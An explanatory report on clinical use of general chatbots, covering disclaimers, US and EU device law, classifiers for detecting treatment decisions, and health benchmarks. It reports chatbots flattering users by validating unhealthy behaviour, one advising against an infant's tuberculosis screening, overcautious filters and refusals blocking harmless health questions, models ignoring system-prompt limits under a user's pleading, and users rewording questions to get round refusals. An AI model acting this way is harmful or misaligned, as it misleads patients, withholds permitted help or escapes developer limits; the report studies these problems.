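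Suppose a family doctor sees a 70-year-old man with an attack of gout. He has kidney disease, so common anti-inflammatory painkillers could harm him, and another doctor has just prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin for his chest infection. The family doctor uses her ordinary ChatGPT account to ask what to prescribe. She describes the gout and the kidney disease but forgets to mention the antibiotic. ChatGPT suggests a low dose of colchicine, a standard gout drug, which is reasonable for the patient she described. But clarithromycin slows the body's removal of colchicine, and the combination can kill, especially in people with kidney disease.

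She has a real clinical question, so the consultation meets the first criterion. It does badly on alternatives, because colchicine's label describes the interaction, her prescribing software may flag it, and a pharmacist would know about it. Consulting ChatGPT would be easier to justify if her patient had a puzzling mixture of symptoms and she had run out of ideas, because she would have fewer good alternatives.

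Some evidence supports using a chatbot this way. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, generalist physicians wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4. But those physicians worked from complete written cases, while her prompt left out the most important fact. On the scale that Radley and colleagues used, the evidence for this consultation would probably rate as less than strong.

The balance of risk and benefit depends on what she does next. If she reads colchicine's label and checks his medication list before signing, she will probably find the problem, and asking ChatGPT will have taken her a minute. If she copies the suggested dose into a prescription, the man could die. Checking the answer against the case she typed in would not be enough, because the error came from what she left out.

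As for consent, she should tell the man that she consulted a chatbot and what she typed. He might also notice that she left out his antibiotic. By these criteria, she can justify asking ChatGPT for options that she then checks, but not prescribing on its answer alone.

The criteria are written for a prescriber, so they are much harder to apply if the man asks ChatGPT himself, perhaps because he has colchicine left over from his last attack. He can't judge the evidence, he doesn't know that the antibiotic matters, and he can't meaningfully consent to a risk he has never heard of. He may have a better case than the doctor, though, because he has fewer alternatives. The FDA gives the lack of an approved option as one of the main reasons a doctor might prescribe off-label, and if the man can't get an appointment for a week, ChatGPT may seem the best help available. Even so, he would be safer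 phoning a pharmacist, who would ask what else he was taking.

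## Does a disclaimer decide what a chatbot is for?

A disclaimer that a chatbot isn't for diagnosis or treatment doesn't settle what the chatbot is for. Under American and European device law, it is only one piece of evidence, which regulators can weigh against the company's advertising. The disclaimer probably holds for an ordinary chatbot sold without medical claims, but it is much weaker for OpenAI's health version of ChatGPT, which reads people's medical records and explains their test results.

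### What the terms now say

OpenAI has changed its rule on licensed advice twice in about a year. From 29 October 2025, its usage policies barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, this could bar a man from asking about his own chest pain. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that ChatGPT would still answer medical questions as before, and that OpenAI was essentially trying to limit its liability for the answers.

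The version in force since 20 November 2026 bars people from building or offering AI tools that give *others* such advice. A patient who asks about herself no longer breaks this rule, although the separate terms of use still forbid using output to make medical decisions about a person. The new version also forbids stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions neither change, unless its phrase "requirements for high-stakes uses" covers them.

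Chua and colleagues compared the main companies' terms early in 2026. The table updates their account of OpenAI's rule for app builders.

| Company | What users accept | Most the company agrees to pay | What app builders may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output is no substitute for professional advice, and they use it at their sole risk | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | Offer tailored medical advice only if a licensed professional is appropriately involved |
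| Google | They should not rely on the services for medical advice | 125% of fees for the past 12 months or $500, whichever is greater | Not offer clinical use |
| Anthropic | They should not rely on output without confirming it independently | Fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater | Offer medical advice if a qualified professional reviews it and users know that AI was involved |

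Someone who uses ChatGPT for free has agreed to limit OpenAI's liability to $100, whatever the injury, though OpenAI acknowledges that some places don't allow such limits. Its terms also make users responsible for evaluating whether output is accurate. That is reasonable to ask of a doctor, but a patient who asks for a diagnosis may not be able to check it.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a lawyer, Brenda Leong, who thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". Few users would dispute that, but the companies' advertising gives them reasons to treat the product as something close to a doctor.

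### What the companies advertise

OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health to a small group in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. In July it opened a redesigned version, described in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), to American adults. The company had found that more than 70% of its testers' health conversations took place outside the separate space. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's connected records in any conversation, if the user allows it. OpenAI said more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health-related questions, up from 230 million in January.

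According to the help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users can connect their hospital records and data from Apple Health. They can select a lab result and get an explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT may also contact them unprompted when a new record arrives or it detects a new trend in their data. The page repeats that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Suppose a woman with kidney disease has a blood test, and the result reaches her connected records before her doctor has looked at it. ChatGPT tells her that her potassium has risen since the last test and suggests raising it at her next appointment. She didn't ask for a medical opinion, but the suggestion implies that the result can wait until then. If the rise is dangerous, following it could delay her treatment by days.

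OpenAI also advertises how well its models do against doctors. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it asked physicians to answer typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared their answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the physicians on every criterion, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI chose the questions and ran the comparison itself, but even if the result is exaggerated, it matters to the legal question because OpenAI published it to tell the public how good ChatGPT's health answers are.

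OpenAI makes bolder claims to clinicians. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, it had physicians test the product in 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare. That leaves about one response in 250 that they did not. OpenAI promotes its hospital product as helping patients "get to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner", beside a picture of a differential diagnosis table with likelihoods. Its sales page offers "clinical-grade intelligence".

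The contrast is sharpest at OpenAI, but Anthropic also promotes medical uses. It launched Claude for Healthcare five days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal* expressed doubt that the words "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" would do much to calm concerns about public use.

### Disclaimers inside the answers

Few patients read terms of use, so a disclaimer is more likely to reach them in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often answers include one. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online and put each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models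 and 0.97% for 2025 models.

Each year's figure averages a different set of models, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. But the decline also appears within OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and none for GPT-4.5. The researchers reached the models through their programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that the consumer apps display around an answer.

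The early disclaimers were also poorly distributed across topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. A patient asking whether two drugs were safe to take together was therefore almost as unlikely to see a disclaimer in 2022 as in 2025.

Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as that it is an AI and isn't qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to someone who is ill. A later study, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both and found at least one in 99% of answers. It also found that newer models made more explicit and urgent referrals for urgent cases. Models may now state their limits less often but still send people to doctors.

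How often chatbots add disclaimers varies widely. Sharma and colleagues found them in 11.7% of one GPT-4o version's answers about mammograms and in none of a later version's. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a similar definition and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap, since a parent asking about a child may prompt more caution. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain questions, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet put a disclaimer on every text answer and on none of their answers about images, though each model was asked only five image questions.

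Sharma's figures for images should also be read with care. They show disclaimers falling to 1.05% of answers in 2025, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, added them to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about skin photographs and mammograms. Including Gemini would raise the average to roughly 10%.

These studies measure what models write, not whether readers pay attention to it. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In KFF's poll, many people never followed up with a professional after asking AI about their health, though some may have had no need to. In early conversations, ChatGPT advised Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, to see a doctor, but he still came to rely on it.

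Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relation to the share that could cause harm. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Only the adaptation would help a reader tell a risky answer from a safe one, because readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer.

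### How American law identifies the intended use

A product is a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA looks for "objective intent", which means the intent shown by a company's words and conduct, whatever its managers privately had in mind.

Evidence of a product's intended use can include its labelling, advertising and design, remarks by sales staff, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. A disclaimer counts as evidence because it is a statement by the company, but it doesn't automatically override the rest.

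Since 2021, the regulation has provided that a device maker's knowledge that healthcare providers are using its device in a new way isn't enough to prove that the maker intends that use. The same limit protects drug makers.

As worded, the limit protects only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or exempted from premarket review, and it concerns use by healthcare providers. ChatGPT has been through none of these processes, and most of the people asking it about their health are not providers. So OpenAI could not rely on the limit if the FDA cited its 300 million weekly users.

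OpenAI's knowledge that people use ChatGPT for medical purposes would be a poor basis, on its own, for calling it a medical device. People also look up symptoms on search engines and track their blood pressure in spreadsheets, and the companies that make these products know it. If knowledge were enough, almost any popular software would be a device. The FDA would need evidence that OpenAI had directed ChatGPT towards medical use.

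For the ordinary ChatGPT, that evidence is mixed. The chatbot answers questions about chest pain in the same way as questions about tax and cooking, and its terms disclaim medical use. But OpenAI trains its models specifically to give better health answers and advertises the results.

The evidence is stronger for Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI designed the product to receive medical records, and it lists a user's medicines and conditions and explains laboratory results. OpenAI also promotes its models' ability to recognise when somebody may need urgent care, which is a form of triage. OpenAI can reply that explaining a result or helping a user prepare for an appointment is education. Congress also made an exception for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, and many uses of the product would qualify. The exception easily covers a chart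 of someone's sleep, but not an unprompted message to a kidney patient about her potassium.

### Decision support for doctors and for patients

Even software with a medical purpose can escape device regulation if it supports a clinician's decisions. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
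2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a healthcare professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

OpenAI's products for clinicians seem to follow this list closely. The company forbids hospital staff to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse images or heart tracings, which fits the first condition. It supplies citations with titles, journals and dates, which help with the fourth. But citations may satisfy the law without leading to a careful review. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had a correct answer usually switched to a wrong one when they thought a citation supported it.

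A product that advises patients fails the third condition, because patients are not healthcare professionals. The fourth condition helps explain this limit. A doctor who reads that a drug is unsafe in kidney disease can check the evidence and disagree, but most patients have to trust the recommendation. So if a company intends its software to recommend treatment to patients, the software is a device, however good its sources are.

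OpenAI can advertise differential diagnoses to doctors and still hope to qualify for the exemption from device review, but making the same claim to patients would invite that review. The disclaimer therefore matters most legally for patients, who are the least able to check the answers.

The FDA relaxed its approach to clinicians' software on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a clinician one specific diagnosis or treatment as a device. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions for exemption. A tool could name penicillin for a patient with syphilis without listing inferior alternatives. The exemption still does not cover software for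 patients. The FDA can decide not to pursue low-risk products for patients, but only Congress can extend the exemption to them.

### Telling a model to stay within the limits

A developer might try to keep a general model within the exemption by instructing it to avoid device-like advice. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025) tests whether this works.

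Researchers told GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 to act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office. The instructions explained that the FDA had not authorised the tool as a device, so it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. The researchers asked first about preventive care and then about one of five emergencies: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times on each model.

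Both models kept to the rules on preventive care, although Llama 3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama 3 did so 52% of the time. When the user then pleaded that they were "just an intern" who didn't know what to do, the rates were lower, at 80% and 36%.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment also tested only one set of instructions. Still, it shows that a company's decision about what its model is for may not control what the model does.

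But strictly obeying the ban would have been worse in several of these cases, because much of the forbidden advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling emergency services, giving naloxone for an opioid overdose or using an adrenaline injector for a severe allergic reaction. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That seems generous, since their own table lists Llama 3 advising aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat.

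They suggest that the FDA may need a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, because it normally authorises a device for a particular purpose and a general model doesn't have one. One possibility is to approve the company instead of each product, though they warn that this would not guarantee that the advice works.

### Intended purpose in Europe

European law relies more heavily on what the manufacturer says. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's "intended purpose" by the information the manufacturer supplies on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, and in its clinical evaluation. British law uses a similar definition. Unlike the American regulation, neither definition refers to the manufacturer's knowledge of how people use the product.

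A disclaimer should therefore count for more in Europe than in the United States if the company's advertising agrees with it. It helps less if the advertising contradicts it, because the European definition of intended purpose also covers promotional material. A company that wrote "not for diagnosis" in its terms and "find out what's causing your symptoms" in its advertisements would have supplied evidence both for and against a diagnostic purpose.

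Under this approach, general models mostly fall outside device law. Under the EU regulation, general-purpose software is not a device merely because people use it in healthcare. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency took a similar position in 2023, writing that a general model was unlikely to be a device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but likely to be one if the developer adapted it for medicine. Anil and colleagues point out that a model that gives general health information is still subject to data-protection law and consumer obligations even if it isn't a device.

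Neither regulator has yet had to apply these definitions to OpenAI's health product at full scale. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of its January launch, and the July version is for users in the United States. The company gave no reason, but device law and health data rules may each have contributed.

### Whether general chatbots should be devices

The main argument against regulating general chatbots as devices is that people, especially those without a doctor, would lose useful information. A developer that faced device review for every health answer might block health questions. In *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon argue that refusing to answer questions about drug interactions would push people towards less reliable sources. They point out that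 doctors may counsel patients about drugs it would be a crime to prescribe.

Device review also suits products that stay the same. Chua and colleagues note that certification typically assumes a fixed scope, while developers revise chatbots continually. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so even a three-month review of the first model would have ended after the second replaced it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* identifies a related problem in the EU rules, which require a manufacturer to define and estimate its device's risks. That is very hard when a model can respond to almost anything.

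Supporters of regulation argue that a chatbot's purpose should be judged by how its company designs and advertises it. If a disclaimer could outweigh both, any company could avoid device law by adding a sentence to its terms. Companies that paid for clinical trials and submitted to review would compete with others that had done neither. Courts and regulators don't let drug companies define a product's purpose by disclaimer, and they count the companies' sales claims against them.

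Other US laws don't fill the gap. The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 state AI statutes, but describes them as narrow and mostly about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. The Trump administration has also authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers problematic.

In January 2026, OpenAI called for a regulatory pathway for consumer AI medical devices, according to BenefitsPRO's *60% of US adults now use AI to navigate health care* (2026). In an April policy blueprint covered by the Advisory Board (2026), it urged the FDA to create review processes for higher-risk AI used in diagnosis and treatment decisions. David Blumenthal, a former US health official, responded that the company was "trying to have their cake and eat it too". His suspicion is understandable, because OpenAI would help shape new rules while its disclaimer kept its consumer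 product outside the existing ones.

Chua and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers would start with closely monitored pilots and earn permission for riskier features as evidence accumulated. They cite Germany, whose regulator takes three months to assess a digital health application and can then allow a 12-month trial. Developers that took part would gain access to public health records and reimbursement, but Chua and colleagues admit that developers may stay away if they think the scheme will slow them down. Two of the three people behind the proposal work for organisations with an interest in the outcome: a public health information service and an AI scribe company.

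The objection about lost information is much weaker against regulating a product that a company builds around medical records and advertises for health than against regulating every health answer from every chatbot. A regulator could require evidence for the health product and leave ordinary ChatGPT alone. The boundary would be imperfect, since most of OpenAI's testers held their health conversations outside the space designed for them, and a company could move its health features into the general product, as OpenAI has since partly done. But the FDA could examine those features wherever they appeared.

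A harder problem is that the legal test penalises openness. When OpenAI has physicians evaluate ChatGPT's health answers and publishes the results, it creates evidence that it intends ChatGPT for medical use. A developer that did no such testing, or didn't publish the results, would look more like the maker of a general tool, even though its users would ask the same questions and face greater risk. Regulators could avoid this by giving more weight to what a company invites its users to do than to whether it has tested its model on those tasks.

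## Can clinical use be detected, and what should the chatbot do then?

Software can detect clinical use well enough for a chatbot to adjust its answer, but not well enough to justify refusing. Most conversations don't concern anyone's treatment, so even an accurate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can raise more false alarms than correct ones. The chatbot therefore needs responses that do little harm when the classifier is wrong, such as asking a question before giving advice.

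### Classifying a single message

Suppose the woman on a blood thinner types, "I take apixaban and I'm having a tooth out on Thursday. Should I skip Wednesday's tablets?" A classifier can recognise this as clinical use in three steps.

Detection starts by classifying whether a message is about health, which rules out most of the traffic. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 202,590 conversations, 7.7% were about health.

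It then decides whether the message concerns a particular person. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, made this distinction in more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Their classifier sorted the conversations into 12 intents, such as general information, symptom questions and managing a condition, and recorded whose health the user was asking about. About 40% were requests for general information, and nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. One in seven of these was about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

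The last step is to decide whether that person has a treatment decision to make, such as whether to skip Wednesday's tablets. Neither team has a category for this, though a developer could use Anthropic's definition of a medical recommendation.

Personal questions phrased in general terms are the hardest to detect. If the woman asks "Do people stop apixaban before dental work?", she may be curious or about to act on the answer. The Microsoft classifier labels unclear cases as general information, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues treat their figure for personal use as a minimum.

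Published error rates are scarce. The Microsoft team reports that clinical scientists agreed with its classifier but gives no figure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a similar classifier, and one of them labelled 100 messages without seeing its answers. The researcher and the classifier agreed on 82%, with a kappa of 0.78 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). With so few messages, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 88%. The sample came only from conversations already classed as health-related, so it can't be used to estimate how many health conversations the topic step missed.

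Most errors were between neighbouring categories, typically when the classifier labelled a message general information and the human chose something more specific. These are the worst errors to make if the aim is to find clinical use. Better categories might help. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) describes a set that researchers built with two clinicians to identify people who genuinely want health advice in large collections of chats.

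### Signals across a conversation

A whole conversation often contains better evidence of clinical use than any one message. A user who uploads her blood test results, lists her morning and evening tablets and mentions the same dizziness on three different days is almost certainly asking about her own care, even if each message alone could be read as curiosity.

Many conversations are too short for a chatbot to detect clinical use. In the patient chats analysed in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, 81.5% of conversations had a single turn. Two-thirds of the messages were about symptoms, so the chatbot often had only one description of a symptom to go on.

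People also mention health details in conversations about other things. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched 179,057 conversations from the same donated histories for personal health details instead of health topics. They found such details in 21%, nearly three times the share that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed as health conversations. Some of the gap comes from Zaman and Hoque's broad definition, which includes diet and sleep, but a filter that screens by topic first will evidently miss some people who mention an illness while asking about work or travel.

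Earlier conversations can also affect whether an answer looks safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had one model compile a profile of each user from the user's earlier disclosures. A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers with and without the profile. With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had looked safe without it were rated high-risk.

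The high-risk share of fitness advice changed most, rising from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. A weightlifting routine is harmless for most people but not for someone who told ChatGPT about an operation last month. These figures cover only the 427 users whose earlier chats revealed something relevant, and their conversations were already riskier than average. Still, a classifier that looked only for symptoms and drug names would miss the weightlifting question.

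### Telling a clinician from a patient

A doctor who asks how to taper an epilepsy drug needs a schedule, but a patient asking the same thing probably needs to speak to her doctor. The developer can try to infer which one is asking. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same donated histories, a classifier sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Its labels matched a human's on 88% of 194 conversations (kappa 0.82).

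That seems to be the nearest published test, and it is easier than recognising a clinician, since a hospital receptionist writing to an insurer is also at work. Other clues are weak. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that medical paperwork was more common on computers and peaked during working hours, but device and time of day would do little to distinguish a doctor using her phone on a night shift from a worried parent. A patient can also claim to be a nurse.

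A licence check is harder to fool. To open ChatGPT for Clinicians, a user enters her National Provider Identifier and a third party verifies her licence, according to OpenAI's help page. The verification matters because anyone can look up a doctor's identifier in a public register. The product is open only to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States, so a registered nurse in Ohio or a GP in Leeds can't use it.

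The check proves that the user holds a licence, but not that her question is about a patient. She also keeps her ordinary ChatGPT workspace and may ask a clinical question there out of habit.

Inferences about users are more acceptable as a reason to add protection than to remove it. OpenAI already applies stricter limits in areas such as eating disorders to users it believes may be under 18. An adult mistaken for a minor gets a more cautious answer than she needed, but a patient mistaken for a doctor might get a drug-tapering schedule and no suggestion that she talk to anyone.

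### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 5,000 of them involve a treatment decision. A classifier flags 95% of those 5,000 (its sensitivity) and ignores 98% of the other 995,000 (its specificity).

| | Treatment decision | No treatment decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 19,900 | 24,650 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 975,100 | 975,350 |
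| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 24,650 flags are right, or about one in five. The classifier wrongly flags just 2% of ordinary conversations, but there are 199 times as many of those as clinical ones.

If the chatbot refused every flagged conversation, it would turn away about four people with other questions for each person facing a treatment decision. It would also answer 250 people it was meant to refuse. If it instead asked "Is this about your own tablets?", the 19,900 people flagged by mistake would each lose a few seconds.

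Developers can improve on this by classifying in stages, first picking out the health conversations and then looking for treatment decisions among them. If 80,000 of the million conversations are about health, and they include all 5,000 treatment decisions, running the same classifier on those alone would produce 1,500 false alarms, and 76% of the flags would be right. But health conversations are harder to classify, because many include questions like the one about stopping apixaban before dental work. If specificity fell to 90% among them, the classifier would produce 7,500 false alarms, and only 39% of the flags would be right.

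How well a filter works depends heavily on the mix of conversations, as a real one shows. Lopez-Martinez tested Claude 3 Sonnet for off-label drug recommendations by checking the chatbot's answers instead of the users' questions. His software picked out the names of drugs and diseases, compared them with the approved uses in an FDA database, and had a language model judge whether the answer recommended an unapproved use.

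The filter caught about 80% of off-label recommendations, and 86% of its flags were right. Every test question concerned a drug with known off-label uses, and roughly one answer in six contained a recommendation. These figures imply a specificity of about 97%, so if only one answer in 200 had contained a recommendation, about one flag in seven would have been right. The filter also did not check doses or contraindications, where errors can be more dangerous than an unapproved use.

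Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that check every request for dangerous content and pass suspicious ones to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The biology classifier also caught everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

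*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which studied the original version, points out that audits of medical chatbots look for unsafe answers and overlook harmless questions that go unanswered. In this case most users got an answer, because Anthropic designed the filter to pass most of the requests it stops to another model. If the filter had refused those requests outright, the same mistakes would have left people without an answer.

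### What to do with a flag

The seven main responses have very different effects on the woman with the apixaban question and on people whose conversations the classifier flags by mistake.

| Response | Effect on the woman | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | She has no help before Thursday | The user loses an answer |
| General information only | She learns the risks but decides alone | The answer is vaguer |
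| Asking for missing facts | She can explain why she takes the drug | The user answers a needless question |
| Sending her to urgent care | Little use, as she has no symptoms | A wasted trip or a fright |
| Standing warning | She sees a notice and may ignore it | The user sees a notice |
| Block on advice to change a prescribed drug | She learns to ask her dentist or prescriber first | The user may have to rephrase |
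| Verified mode for clinicians | None, as she has no licence | None for patients |

Refusal is the easiest response to defend in public and probably the least useful. The woman still has to decide what to do on Wednesday, and she may ask a worse source. She can also get around the refusal by rewording her question, as Sam Nelson did. Refusal makes more sense when the chatbot has nothing useful to offer once it leaves out the harmful part, such as when someone asks only for help hiding a dose change from her doctor.

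The chatbot could give general information, correctly explaining that stopping apixaban raises the risk of a stroke and that continuing it raises the risk of bleeding, but this wouldn't help her tell which risk is greater for her.

The chatbot can ask for missing facts, such as why she takes apixaban, whether her kidneys are healthy and what the dentist told her. This would help with the incomplete descriptions that probably explain much of the poor performance in the Oxford trial. But she may leave before the questions end, since many health conversations last a single turn. The chatbot should therefore give the safest provisional advice first, which here is to keep taking the tablets until she has spoken to the dentist or the prescriber, and ask only a few questions.

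Sending people to urgent care works only if the chatbot recognises the danger and acts on it. In Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health sometimes recognised the danger but didn't act on it. Gizmodo describes a case of impending respiratory failure in which the chatbot identified an early warning sign and still told the patient to wait. A second model could check for this kind of contradiction before the user sees the answer. Too much caution is also a problem, because a chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to hospital will soon lose its users' trust, including the trust of those who do have a brain bleed.

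A standing warning costs almost nothing but probably achieves little, like any disclaimer that appears on every answer.

Blocking advice to change a prescribed drug is the most promising of the narrow rules. Such advice is easier to define than "medical advice", and software can check the chatbot's answers for it. The block would also have prevented the tapering schedule that Bowen Wan's parents allege ChatGPT designed for her epilepsy drug. The chatbot could still have explained what the drug does and helped her write to her doctor about its side effects.

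An absolute block would be dangerous, though. A patient who has mistakenly taken weekly methotrexate every day must stop at once, as must someone whose face swells after a first dose of an antibiotic. The same conflict arose in emergencies under Weissman and colleagues' ban on device-like advice. A workable rule would let the chatbot tell people to hold off on the next dose and get urgent help, but would not let it propose a new dose or a tapering plan.

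Such a rule would get in the way of doctors, who adjust doses every day. The best argument for a verified mode is that it lets a developer be stricter with the public without making the product useless to professionals, although clinicians who can't pass the licence check would face the same restrictions as the public.

### How developers test these behaviours

The best-known test is OpenAI's HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese alternative, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points for something specific, such as whether the answer refers the user to a doctor when it should (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For the apixaban question, a physician might write criteria that award points for asking why the woman takes the drug and deduct points for telling her to stop. GPT-4.1,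 an OpenAI model, scores the answers.

Adding up points can hide a dangerous omission, because an answer that doesn't mention strokes can make up the lost points by being clear and thorough elsewhere. The Chinese benchmark gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but an answer can reach that threshold without meeting the most important one. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for a different reason: its physicians chose and weighted the criteria by hand, with no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

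HealthBench Professional, a newer set, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Its scoring adjusts for answer length because length can influence an automated marker, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes.

OpenAI's own results are encouraging. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers failed to ask for needed context less often than physicians' written answers did. Its automated monitors of real health conversations also found that the share of responses with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% over two months in the spring of 2026. OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the monitor's error rate, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. In September, OpenAI had to correct the HealthBench scores in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the test wrongly.

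Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's findings are less reassuring, because Gemini rated 21–26% of real health conversations in the four countries as high-risk. The share was 40–48% for questions about managing a condition, compared with 8–12% for general information. So a classifier that detected clinical use would also catch many of the high-risk conversations.

One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 56 of them, ChatGPT answered without referring the user to a professional or played down the urgency. It advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

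They also found that the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, which rates each conversation by its worst answer. If newer models keep people talking longer, they have more chances to give a bad answer. The conversations end in February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, so the company's later improvements may be real. The volunteers were online gig workers, and nobody checked whether any of them came to harm.

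### Long conversations

Scott Winters's lawyers say long, intimate conversations made ChatGPT less cautious, while Sam Nelson's parents say a new model did. These explanations are hard to separate when a user talks to the same chatbot for a year.

Conversation length could matter for technical reasons. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, warn that a long run of messages can overload this space and degrade the model's answers, without the user being able to see how full it is. Suppose a woman with epilepsy mentions lamotrigine in her first message. Sixty messages later she writes, "Feeling fine on the lower one, shall I drop again?" If the earlier messages have dropped out, nothing in her question shows that she is asking about reducing a drug that prevents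 seizures.

Classifiers can miss earlier context in the same way. The ones Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used to label messages and rate answers received only the last five exchanges. A live filter with the same limit would not flag her question.

Tone may matter as well, because a chatbot that has agreed with someone for months is likely to keep agreeing. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, a quarter of the high-risk conversations contained answers that validated unhealthy behaviour or encouraged the user to rely on ChatGPT instead of professionals.

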